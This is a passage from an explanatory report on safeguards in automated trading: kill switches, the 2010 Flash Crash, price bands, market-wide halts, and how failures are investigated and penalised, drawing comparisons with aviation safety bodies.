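Under Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders, including clients' orders, on every venue where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so it can cancel a faulty strategy's orders and leave the rest alone.

A running algorithm can send new orders right after the firm cancels the old ones, so Article 14 also requires firms to be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market. They need a policy on when to use the kill switch and a plan for managing any remaining orders and positions.

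A kill switch can't reverse a trade. Suppose a faulty algorithm has bought $30 million of shares and has open orders for another $70 million. The switch cancels the open orders, but the firm still has to sell the $30 million of shares, possibly at a loss. Knight Capital would have had the same problem on a far larger scale, though its unwanted positions would have been about $150 million smaller for each minute sooner it stopped trading.

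RTS 6 lets the firm decide who may use the switch and when. Staff may hesitate, because stopping a healthy algorithm costs money and somebody will have to explain the decision. But if a needless stop costs $100,000 and missing a real fault costs $10 million, stopping makes sense once the chance of a real fault is above about 1%. Few traders would feel confident enough to stop trading at those odds. A firm can help by writing down the triggers in advance and not punishing false alarms.

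The US Market Access Rule requires automatic limits but does not expressly require a kill switch. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* asks highly automated firms what controls they use, "such as kill switches", when an algorithm misbehaves. A firm without one would face difficult questions from an examiner, but would not necessarily have broken a rule.

Exchanges have kill switches too. EU venues must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member's own systems have failed and it asks them to, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended it. US exchanges offer similar tools, which are generally optional for members. An exchange's switch works even if the firm's computers have failed, but it cancels only the orders on that exchange, and US shares trade on more than a dozen.

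Regulators do not appear to publish how often firms use their kill switches. RTS 6 requires a yearly test of the wider continuity arrangements, but does not specify whether staff must cancel live orders. FINRA's published examination findings on market access do not mention kill switches. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical trading desk would take seconds or minutes to stop trading.

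### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A kill switch is also little help when every firm's software is doing what its owner intended. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its algorithm targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it had to sell.

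The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by CFTC and SEC staff, describes how high-frequency traders then bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

There were too few buyers. Over those 13 minutes, investors who were selling for their own reasons, including the fund company, sold about 80,000 contracts net, while similar investors bought about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders had to buy the remaining 30,000. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses account-level records to show that the market's short-term intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 between them. Other traders bought futures and sold shares to offset them, which spread the fall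 to the stock market.

By 2:45:28 p.m., open orders to buy E-minis had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price beyond a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction.

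Prices steadied and began to recover, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back where it had started. But the pause had not covered individual shares, and many kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, with some shares selling for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause with bringing buyers back. The timing fits, but CME was judging its own safeguard, and a single recovery can't show what would have happened without the pause. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider, so the pause probably worked by letting buy orders, many of them from computers, build up before the next trade.

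Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices collapsed, whereas slower market makers did. This suggests that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, though they also lacked the capacity to stop it. The sell programme may not fully explain the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to it, and he pleaded guilty to related charges the following year.

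The stock market already had circuit breakers, but they did not halt trading that afternoon. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest, short of the 10% fall needed to trigger the first halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not allow that halt after 2:30 p.m., according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and FINRA.

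### Price bands for single stocks

US exchanges responded by pausing trading in individual stocks, first in a simple trial and later through price bands. The "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies' shares and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. Low-priced shares have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

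A large company's stock with an average price of $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $95, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if, in that time, buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 or the sellers cancel their orders. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can add another five.

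The band moves with the average, so it catches sudden price moves but not gradual ones. A stock falling by a steady 1% a minute would usually stay within about 4% of its recent average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. This is deliberate, since a steady fall may reflect real news, but a faulty algorithm that moves the price gradually might never trigger the safeguard.

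The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 countdowns that year, of which 10,763 led to pauses, or about 43 a day among more than 10,000 securities. Roughly nine in ten countdowns ended without a pause, so the 15-second wait filters out many brief gaps in trading. The committee, which consists of the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to change the daytime bands. Its counts are better evidence that the mechanism runs smoothly than that it gets investors better prices.

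### Halting the whole market

When most of the market falls together, exchanges stop trading in all US-listed shares and their options. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* gives the three thresholds, which exchanges measure against the S&P 500's close on the previous day. The table assumes a close of 6,000.

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
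| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. If trading resumes with the index at 5,600 and the index falls to 5,580 again, trading continues unless the index reaches 5,220. The EU has no equivalent halt that covers all its markets. Its exchanges set their own thresholds, mostly for individual securities.

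The US thresholds have changed several times. The original ones, from 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were 12% and 19% at the time. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage of the index, and on 27 October 1997 a 350-point trigger halted trading after a fall of only 4.5%. The exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% the next year, found these too high in the Flash Crash, and adopted the present levels in 2012. Somebody still needs to check that an automatic safeguard's settings make sense, as the Citigroup case also shows.

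### What people do during a halt

When the stock market falls 7%, computers halt trading without human approval, but people still have to coordinate the halt with other markets. In March 2020, when halts were triggered four times, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before each one. CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

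Traders and investors use a halt to check the news, reprice their holdings and change their orders. Halting trading in a single company's shares can be especially useful when the problem is false information. During the Emulex hoax of 2000, Nasdaq stopped trading in the company's shares, and Emulex denied the story before trading resumed. AI agents that sell on a fake headline may sell again after a five-minute halt if nobody has corrected it.

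Exchanges restart trading with an auction, which collects orders and sets the single price at which the most shares can trade. They rehearse market-wide halts much more openly than firms rehearse kill switches. At the time of the MWCB Working Group's study, the industry ran four tests a year, and each exchange had to join at least two. The group recommended that the most important trading firms take part in the tests every year and attest that they could receive the halt messages and send orders afterwards.

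### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt could make a crash worse if investors sell early to avoid being locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, and Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024. In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as the market nears the threshold for a halt, because they won't be able to sell during it. Their selling lowers prices and makes the halt more likely.

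In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

The rule was probably not the only cause, since investors were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. But the thresholds were too close together. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would leave investors unable to trade until the next day. The US halt of October 1997 had a similar design, and the market also fell quickly to the second threshold after reopening. Today's US rules leave six percentage points between the first two thresholds,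 and the second brings only another 15-minute halt.

Evidence from March 2020 suggests that this helps. The WFE, the global association of exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March but did not reach 7%. On other days it kept falling after the halt, which the group took as a sign that the 7% threshold had not been pulling prices towards it. This last argument is weak, because the threshold could have pulled prices to 7% before bad news pushed them lower.

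In a 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits, Cho and colleagues found that prices moved faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. The effect seems real in some markets, and probably depends on how close the next threshold is and how long traders expect to be unable to trade. Nobody has been able to test this for the 20% US threshold because it has never been triggered.

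### Does trading calm down afterwards?

The four halts of March 2020 are the main test of the present US system.

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group compared the days of the halts with January 2020 and with the rest of that turbulent spring. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices fluctuated less after the reopening auctions, and trading in the auctions held up. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market "without causing harm".

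The exchanges and large trading firms that produced that study had designed or operated under the rules they were judging. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the halts from those of other events on those days, including news from central banks. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes around the halts with changes in a control group, and found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. However, trading volume rose too, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The two studies are compatible if trading is volatile in the first minutes after a halt and calmer for the rest of the day.

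Research on single stocks is similarly mixed. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with periods when similar stocks had moved just as much without a halt. Volatility was 50% to 115% higher on the first full day after a halt than after those periods. Exchange staff called these older halts, often because of news, so the news itself may explain part of the difference. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the automatic pauses introduced after the Flash Crash and found that they tended to break price trends and help the market find a better price, but also increased volatility and trading costs.

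Pausing trading in some securities can make others harder to price. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Most of these pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers price a fund from the shares inside it, and they couldn't do so reliably when many of those shares had not opened or were paused. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings.

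Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading in funds after a pause. If an auction would produce an extreme price, the exchange now extends the auction and widens the permitted range, instead of reopening at a price that sets off another pause. Two exchanges already did this in March 2020, and funds listed there were less likely to pause again than funds on Nasdaq, which adopted the change later. The funds on each exchange differ, so this evidence is only suggestive.

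### What stopping costs

A halt protects people from bad prices by preventing them from trading, which can also hurt them. An investor who has borrowed against shares may need to sell them that day to repay the loan. If trading resumes at a price another 5% lower, the halt has cost that investor money, although it may have saved someone else from selling in a panic.

Kill switches can leave a firm with only one of two trades that were meant to offset each other. Suppose a market maker has just bought $50 million of shares and has open orders to sell $50 million of futures as a hedge. If a kill switch cancels all its orders, the firm still holds the shares but has no hedge, so a 2% fall in their price would cost it $1 million. A good kill switch policy would let staff cancel the faulty strategy's orders and keep, or quickly replace, the hedges.

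Traders may also move to whatever is still open. In the Flash Crash, only the futures market paused, and the disruption continued in the stock market. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts began, which left some people without hedges they thought they had. Coordination between markets reduces this problem. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its share-index futures five minutes before the stock market, which gives traders a price to work from when shares resume trading.

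### Halts in the middle of the night

US exchanges began trading shares for 23 hours a day, five days a week, on the evening of 6 December 2026. Markets are much thinner at night. According to *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (Randall, 2026), the gap between buying and selling prices is 2.5 to 3.1 times wider than during the day, and overnight trading is still less than 1% of share volume. A modest order could therefore move a price a long way. As one precaution, the exchanges accept only orders that specify a price limit.

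The usual price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduced temporary bands of 20% from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Exchanges set them once each evening from the closing price and the last trade before 7:45 p.m. If a stock closed at $100 and that last trade was at $104, it could trade overnight between $80 and $124.80.

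The bands must also extend at least $3 in each direction for any stock that closed at $1 or more. A $5 stock can trade anywhere between $2 and $8, so the bands protect investors from absurd prices but not from a 60% fall.

When a stock reaches a band overnight, trading does not pause automatically. Staff at the stock's main exchange decide whether to halt it, and a halt lasts until at least 4 a.m. This gives people more say than they have during the day, at a time when they are likely to perform worst. A mistaken halt also does more harm because staff can't reverse it an hour later. But reopening a thinly traded stock at 2 a.m. might produce a worse price than waiting.

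The overnight price bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company announcements, and the daytime bands don't begin until 9:30 a.m. There is a similar gap after 4 p.m. In a July 2025 poll reported in MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), 74% of respondents wanted price bands in all open hours. MEMX, an exchange, doubted that halts were also needed. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues for extending coordinated halts in shares and futures to the hours before the market opens. Optiver, a market maker, would benefit from being able to hedge in both, but so would many of its customers.

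The SEC approved the temporary bands after receiving no public comments. Exchanges plan to collect data on overnight trading and propose permanent rules later. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reported that in the week of the launch, exchanges were still deciding how to resume trading after a failure of the central price feeds.

AI agents could make the night-time rules more important, because they can trade while their owners sleep. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, automatic halts removed the extra fall that AI agents caused, but the overnight session doesn't have them. Apparently no one has published a test of whether AI agents that know the halt thresholds would sell before the market reaches them.

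### Whether the SEC's reforms would weaken these safeguards

In June 2026 the SEC proposed what would be one of the biggest changes to US share-trading rules in two decades. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) explains that the proposal would remove two rules. One generally stops a market from trading at a worse price than another market displays. The other restricts quotes that match or overlap with quotes on other markets. The public comment period closed on 17 August.

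*SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)* does not list price bands or market-wide halts among the proposed changes. They rest on separate exchange rules and an SEC-approved plan, so they would stay in place under the proposal. Kill switches would too, because they are part of firms' own controls and the exchanges' services.

The new rules could still have side effects. The price bands use the average of recent trades, and a pause depends on the best quotes across all exchanges. If more trades took place away from the best price, or quotes overlapped more often, the bands might trip at slightly different times. The SEC asked for comments on such consequences, including for plans of this kind, according to Charltons Quantum (2026). *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in October that the SEC may also propose further changes in early 2027. Anyone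 who wants the pauses to keep working as they do now has reason to ask the SEC to test the new rules against a day like 24 August 2015 before adopting them.

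## Investigating failures and enforcing the rules

The agency that investigates an airliner crash is usually separate from the regulators that wrote the safety rules and approved the aircraft. In automated trading, the regulators that wrote the rules also investigate failures, and they may decide whom to fine. Aviation's arrangement is better at explaining failures to the rest of the industry, though aviation regulators don't always act on the explanation.

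### How aviation investigates accidents

Under ICAO's standards, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Investigators try to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, and should publish a final report within a year if possible. Ethiopia took more than three and a half years to publish its final report on the second MAX crash.

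The NTSB, an independent board with five members, investigates air accidents in the United States. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and France's BEA do similar work. Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010), in *The National Transportation Safety Board*, put the NTSB's full-time staff at only 400 and attributed much of its success to the outside experts it can call on, including people from the manufacturer and the airline. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), in *Safety in the Skies*, found that this arrangement usually works well but creates conflicts of interest. For example, investigators could hardly have understood MCAS without help from Boeing's engineers, but Boeing had the most to lose from the findings.

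Investigators also rely on two flight recorders. One stores readings such as speed, control positions and autopilot settings for at least 25 hours. The other records cockpit sound, and in most US airliners it keeps only the last two hours. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the emergency. In May 2024 Congress passed a law requiring a move to 25-hour voice recorders.

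### Learning from near misses

In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill about six weeks earlier after misreading the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

Two years later, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how often something happens, but the reports can still reveal a confusing display or procedure before it causes a fatal accident.

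A regulator also has to use the information it collects. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it. Knight's staff had similarly overlooked 97 emails.

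### Orders and recommendations

The FAA can respond to a dangerous fault by issuing an airworthiness directive, which aircraft owners must obey by law. Most directives require repairs or inspections by a deadline and let the aircraft keep flying until then. For example, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines* (2026) replaced a directive that had owners check their engine oil repeatedly for bronze particles. But the day after the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA used an emergency directive to ground 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

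The FAA is much slower to punish. It took 20 months to propose a $3.1 million fine against Boeing for safety violations over a period that included the accident.

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. The transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The board tracks each recommendation until it is closed. This usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that after the Washington collision, the board blamed FAA and Army safety oversight, among other causes, and made 50 recommendations. Six months after the final report, the NTSB's chair said that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed.

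The FAA seems to accept most NTSB recommendations, though the available figures are old. In an undated article, Pimentel cites an FAA fact sheet saying that the two agencies "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time". AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, also undated, gives a success rate of almost 82% for more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. That figure also covers railways, ships and roads, and includes recommendations to recipients other than the FAA.

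Neither figure measures how much safer flying became. An agreed course of action may not have been finished, and a new chart symbol counts as much in the percentages as new equipment for every airliner. The remaining fifth may include the most expensive and important changes. The FAA can also have good reasons to refuse. The NTSB has long wanted infants to have their own seats, but the FAA concluded that the extra fares would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous.

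### How market regulators find failures

The SEC and FINRA routinely examine broker-dealers. Examiners ask for a firm's limits, test results and written procedures, and check whether the firm can justify them. FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, a 2017 account of such findings, describes a firm that let an affiliate's traders buy up to several billion dollars of securities in total and had no data to support that limit. Another firm would block an order only if it exceeded five times the security's usual daily trading volume.

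Unlike an accident investigator, an examiner can find a loose trading limit before it causes a loss. But firms usually see only a summary of what examiners found at other firms, without names and often without enough detail to check their own systems.

Serious cases go to enforcement staff, who can demand documents and testimony. Most firms then settle, often without admitting or denying the findings. The resulting order can be very informative, as Knight's was. But the firm negotiates over it, and the SEC only has to establish that the firm broke a rule, not explain what other firms, the exchange or the SEC itself should have done differently.

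### The record of Market Access Rule cases

The SEC doesn't appear to publish a running total of cases under the Market Access Rule. The table covers five prominent ones and may leave out others.

| Firm and date of order | What went wrong | Penalty | Compared with loss or revenue | Time to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, October 2013 | Old code sent runaway orders | $12 million | Under 3% of its trading loss | 14 months |
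| Wedbush, November 2014 | Customers traded without adequate checks by the broker | $2.4 million | Unknown | Over 3 years from the first violations |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2014 | Staff raised a limit for a customer's rogue trader | $4 million | Unknown | 25 months |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2015 | Software sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders | $7 million | About 18% of its $38 million loss | 22 months |
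| Merrill Lynch, September 2016 | Limits were too high to stop orders that disrupted prices at least 15 times | $12.5 million | Under 0.02% of its parent's annual revenue | Over 2 years from the last disruption |

The median penalty was $7 million. FINRA and the exchanges also enforce the rule. In 2019, for example, they fined Credit Suisse $6.5 million for conduct that began in 2010. British regulators took about two years to fine Citigroup, but their fines exceeded the bank's trading loss.

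These penalties look too small to deter a large firm by themselves. Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by neglecting its controls and has a 5% chance each year of a $7 million fine. The expected fine is only $350,000 a year. The danger of losing hundreds of millions, as Knight did, is a much stronger reason to be careful. Penalties matter more when other people bear the losses, as happened when Merrill Lynch's customers moved prices for everyone else.

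However, the record can't show how many accidents the rule prevented, because it doesn't include how many firms had weak controls or how many improved them after reading about a case. A drop in SEC cases could mean that firms are complying better or that the SEC is looking less hard. The long delays are easier to interpret. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 in a day, but trading firms may run the same kind of faulty system for two years before the SEC publishes an order explaining what went wrong at another firm.

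### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC has had to reconstruct market accidents from records that many firms and exchanges kept separately. In 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, it told the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported finishing it in July 2024.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order for shares or options. The CAT links these steps into one history of the order. It also uses a code to connect a customer's trades at different brokers.

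A trader might place large sell orders through one broker to push the price down, buy at the lower price through another, and then cancel the sell orders. The SEC's older system, electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so it would show an ordinary purchase. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would also show the cancelled orders and that the same customer placed them and made the purchase.

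The CAT doesn't cover futures, where the Flash Crash began, so the SEC would still need the CFTC's records to reconstruct a similar event. Like a radar track of a flight, the CAT also can't show what a trader saw on the screen, or why an algorithm or AI agent chose an order.

The main complaint about the CAT is its cost. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted $248 million for 2025. The budget was higher partly because the CAT took in 154 trillion records in 2024, about ten times as many as its designers had planned for. After several cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

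The exchanges and FINRA run the system together, with one vote for each exchange. FINRA complains that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else. Brokers pay much of the bill but have no vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. An interim arrangement splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers for the buyer and seller, but brokers can't be billed after March 2028.

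The other dispute is over privacy. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce warned that an official with access to the data could use it to "stalk personal or political enemies", according to PLANADVISER's *Financial Regulators Consider Responses to Advanced AI Threats*. The American Securities Association, an industry group, fears that hackers using advanced AI could steal the data. In April 2026 it wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, calling for the SEC to stop collecting retail investors' personal information and for the information already in the CAT to be destroyed.

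By then the SEC had already dropped most of this requirement. The CAT no longer has to hold names, addresses or birth dates, and the SEC must ask a broker to find out who a customer is. This makes a leak less harmful but slows investigations. The change doesn't fully answer Peirce's objection, because an official can still ask the broker.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. Firms would keep reporting much the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that earlier supporters of public funding included Nasdaq, Citadel and FINRA, and that comments close on 25 January 2027. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* argues that the present arrangement has led to insular decisions and overspending.

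*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the expected saving at more than $100 million a year. Some of that saving may already have occurred, because the 2026 budget is $92 million below the first 2025 budget.

Public ownership would give the SEC a stronger reason to control spending and make clear who is responsible for a leak. But the CAT's 2026 budget equals about 7% of the SEC's own, so if Congress didn't provide extra money, the SEC would have to fund the database from the same budget that pays its examiners. In August, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said the agency would evaluate whether it had the resources for the job, according to Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*.

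### Proposals for a market safety board

No permanent body investigates market accidents the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, told Congress in 2008 that it should create one. Lo, Fielding and Yang later presented the NTSB, which has no regulatory authority, as a model for finance. They said it can explain accidents definitively because it lets every interested party take part in its investigations. Fuller writes in *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB* that the board's reports help to "guard the guardians".

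Stanton (2009), in *Creating a Financial System Safety Board*, proposed a five-member board that could demand information but not enforce its advice. Regulators would have to answer its reports in writing. Stanton thought a council of existing regulators would avoid subjects that embarrassed its own members. He also wanted the board to be funded outside Congress's annual spending bills, because financial companies had used those bills to pressure regulators.

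The Flash Crash supports the case for a separate board. SEC and CFTC staff explained the crash in less than five months, but they were partly judging safeguards that their own agencies had approved. Their report did not identify Navinder Sarao, whom US authorities charged five years later. A former senator then said there were still "more questions than answers" and called for an independent commission with subpoena power, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Former Senator Calls on Congress to Investigate ‘Flash Crash’* (2015).

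Some supporters disagreed about what the board should investigate. Lo wanted it to cover financial failures in general, while Stanton thought it should leave most individual failures to existing regulators and concentrate on threats to the whole system. Stanton's board might not investigate a case like Knight's. There are practical objections too. A board would cost money, trading firms would resist sharing their code, and a detailed public explanation could help someone cause the next crash. An independent board could also perform poorly. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, compared the NTSB with the US Chemical Safety Board, which had faltered despite a similar role.

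Congress never created the board. In 2010 it set up the Office of Financial Research, which can demand data from financial firms, but the office is part of the Treasury and studies risks in general. A small board could still be useful if it investigated only accidents above a set size and kept trade secrets out of its reports. It would cost far less than the CAT and could use the CAT's data.

### The case for fewer rules

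Bell (2015), in *Beyond Regulation*, argues that another layer of rules could make markets less safe, because firms that fear punishment hide their mistakes. She points out that regulators have tried for 40 years to fix the flow of price information between markets, and each attempt has mostly moved the advantage from one group of traders to another. She also credits high-frequency trading with lowering investors' costs. She proposes a reporting system modelled on NASA's instead of new rules. Trading firms would confidentially report errors involving people and automation to a neutral body.

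This is a good idea. Other firms, for example, had no easy way to learn from Knight's earlier loss on leftover test data. The CAT's costs also support Bell's general point that regulators underestimate what their demands will cost.

But aviation's reporting system depends partly on strict rules. Pilots have a strong reason to report because the FAA can suspend their licences if they don't. A promise of leniency from a market regulator that rarely punished anyone would give people little reason to report. Bell's proposal would therefore work better alongside enforcement than in place of it.

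### Staffing, money and presidential control

Regulators also need enough people to investigate. Atkins told Congress in May 2025 that the SEC's staff had fallen from about 5,000 to 4,200 since the previous autumn. The FAA dismissed several hundred probationary employees in February 2025, but no air traffic controllers. Neither figure shows how many examiners or inspectors the agencies lost, or how good they were at their jobs. But both agencies have since taken on more work, including the SEC's planned takeover of the CAT and the FAA's expansion of SMART.

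The SEC is meant to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. When Caroline Crenshaw, a Democrat, left in January 2026, three Republicans remained. They could still adopt rules and approve settlements, but there was no Democrat to publish dissents, which outsiders often use to find weak points in a decision.

Presidents now have more control over such agencies. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had protected the commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's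 *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The court treated the Federal Reserve differently.

The effect varies between the agencies that oversee automation:

- The SEC's founding law never expressly protected its commissioners, but courts had long assumed that it did. That assumption is now very hard to defend. A February 2025 executive order had already told independent agencies to send important draft rules to the White House for review.
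- The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so the president already controlled it and the ruling changes little.
- The NTSB's members have protection in law, but President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The majority accepted that some offices don't involve executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Board members could argue that theirs are among them, because the NTSB can't regulate anyone. But the NTSB also decides appeals against FAA penalties, which weakens that argument.

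Supporters say the ruling restores democratic control. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, defends the president's power to remove anyone who exercises executive authority. Voters can at least hold a president responsible for a regulator's failures. Independence also has a mixed record, as the SEC was independent when it missed repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud.

The argument for presidential control is weaker for accident investigators, because they don't make policy. An NTSB member may have to say that the FAA contributed to 67 deaths while the president is defending the FAA. A member who can be fired for that finding has a reason to soften it, and the public might never know it was softened.

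### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators are using AI partly to cope with the volume of data. CFTC Chairman Michael Selig said in October 2026 that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). FINRA uses machine learning to look for manipulation. After the Washington collision, the FAA began using machine learning to search incident reports for other dangerous places.

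People still have to check the software's alerts, most of which may be false. Suppose 100 of every million trading patterns are manipulative, and a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would produce about 10,090 alerts, only 90 of them real. Investigators who correctly dismiss more than 99 of every 100 alerts could easily dismiss a real one by mistake.

The system would also miss ten manipulative patterns, and nobody would review them unless investigators sampled unflagged trades. Regulators could test both the software and the staff by planting known cases in the data. They ask firms for this kind of evidence, but none of these agencies appears to publish results from such tests.

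### Why flying became safer

Flying has become much safer under this system of oversight. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and colleagues calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about a 39-fold improvement.

*A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation* (Vascik, Oye and McCray, 2014) concludes that the NTSB helped reduce accidents by making the industry keep updating its standards. That is plausible, but over the same period jet engines became more reliable, weather forecasts got better, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies safely. Airlines and manufacturers also had commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Accidents kept falling after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, so economic regulation was evidently not what kept passengers safe.

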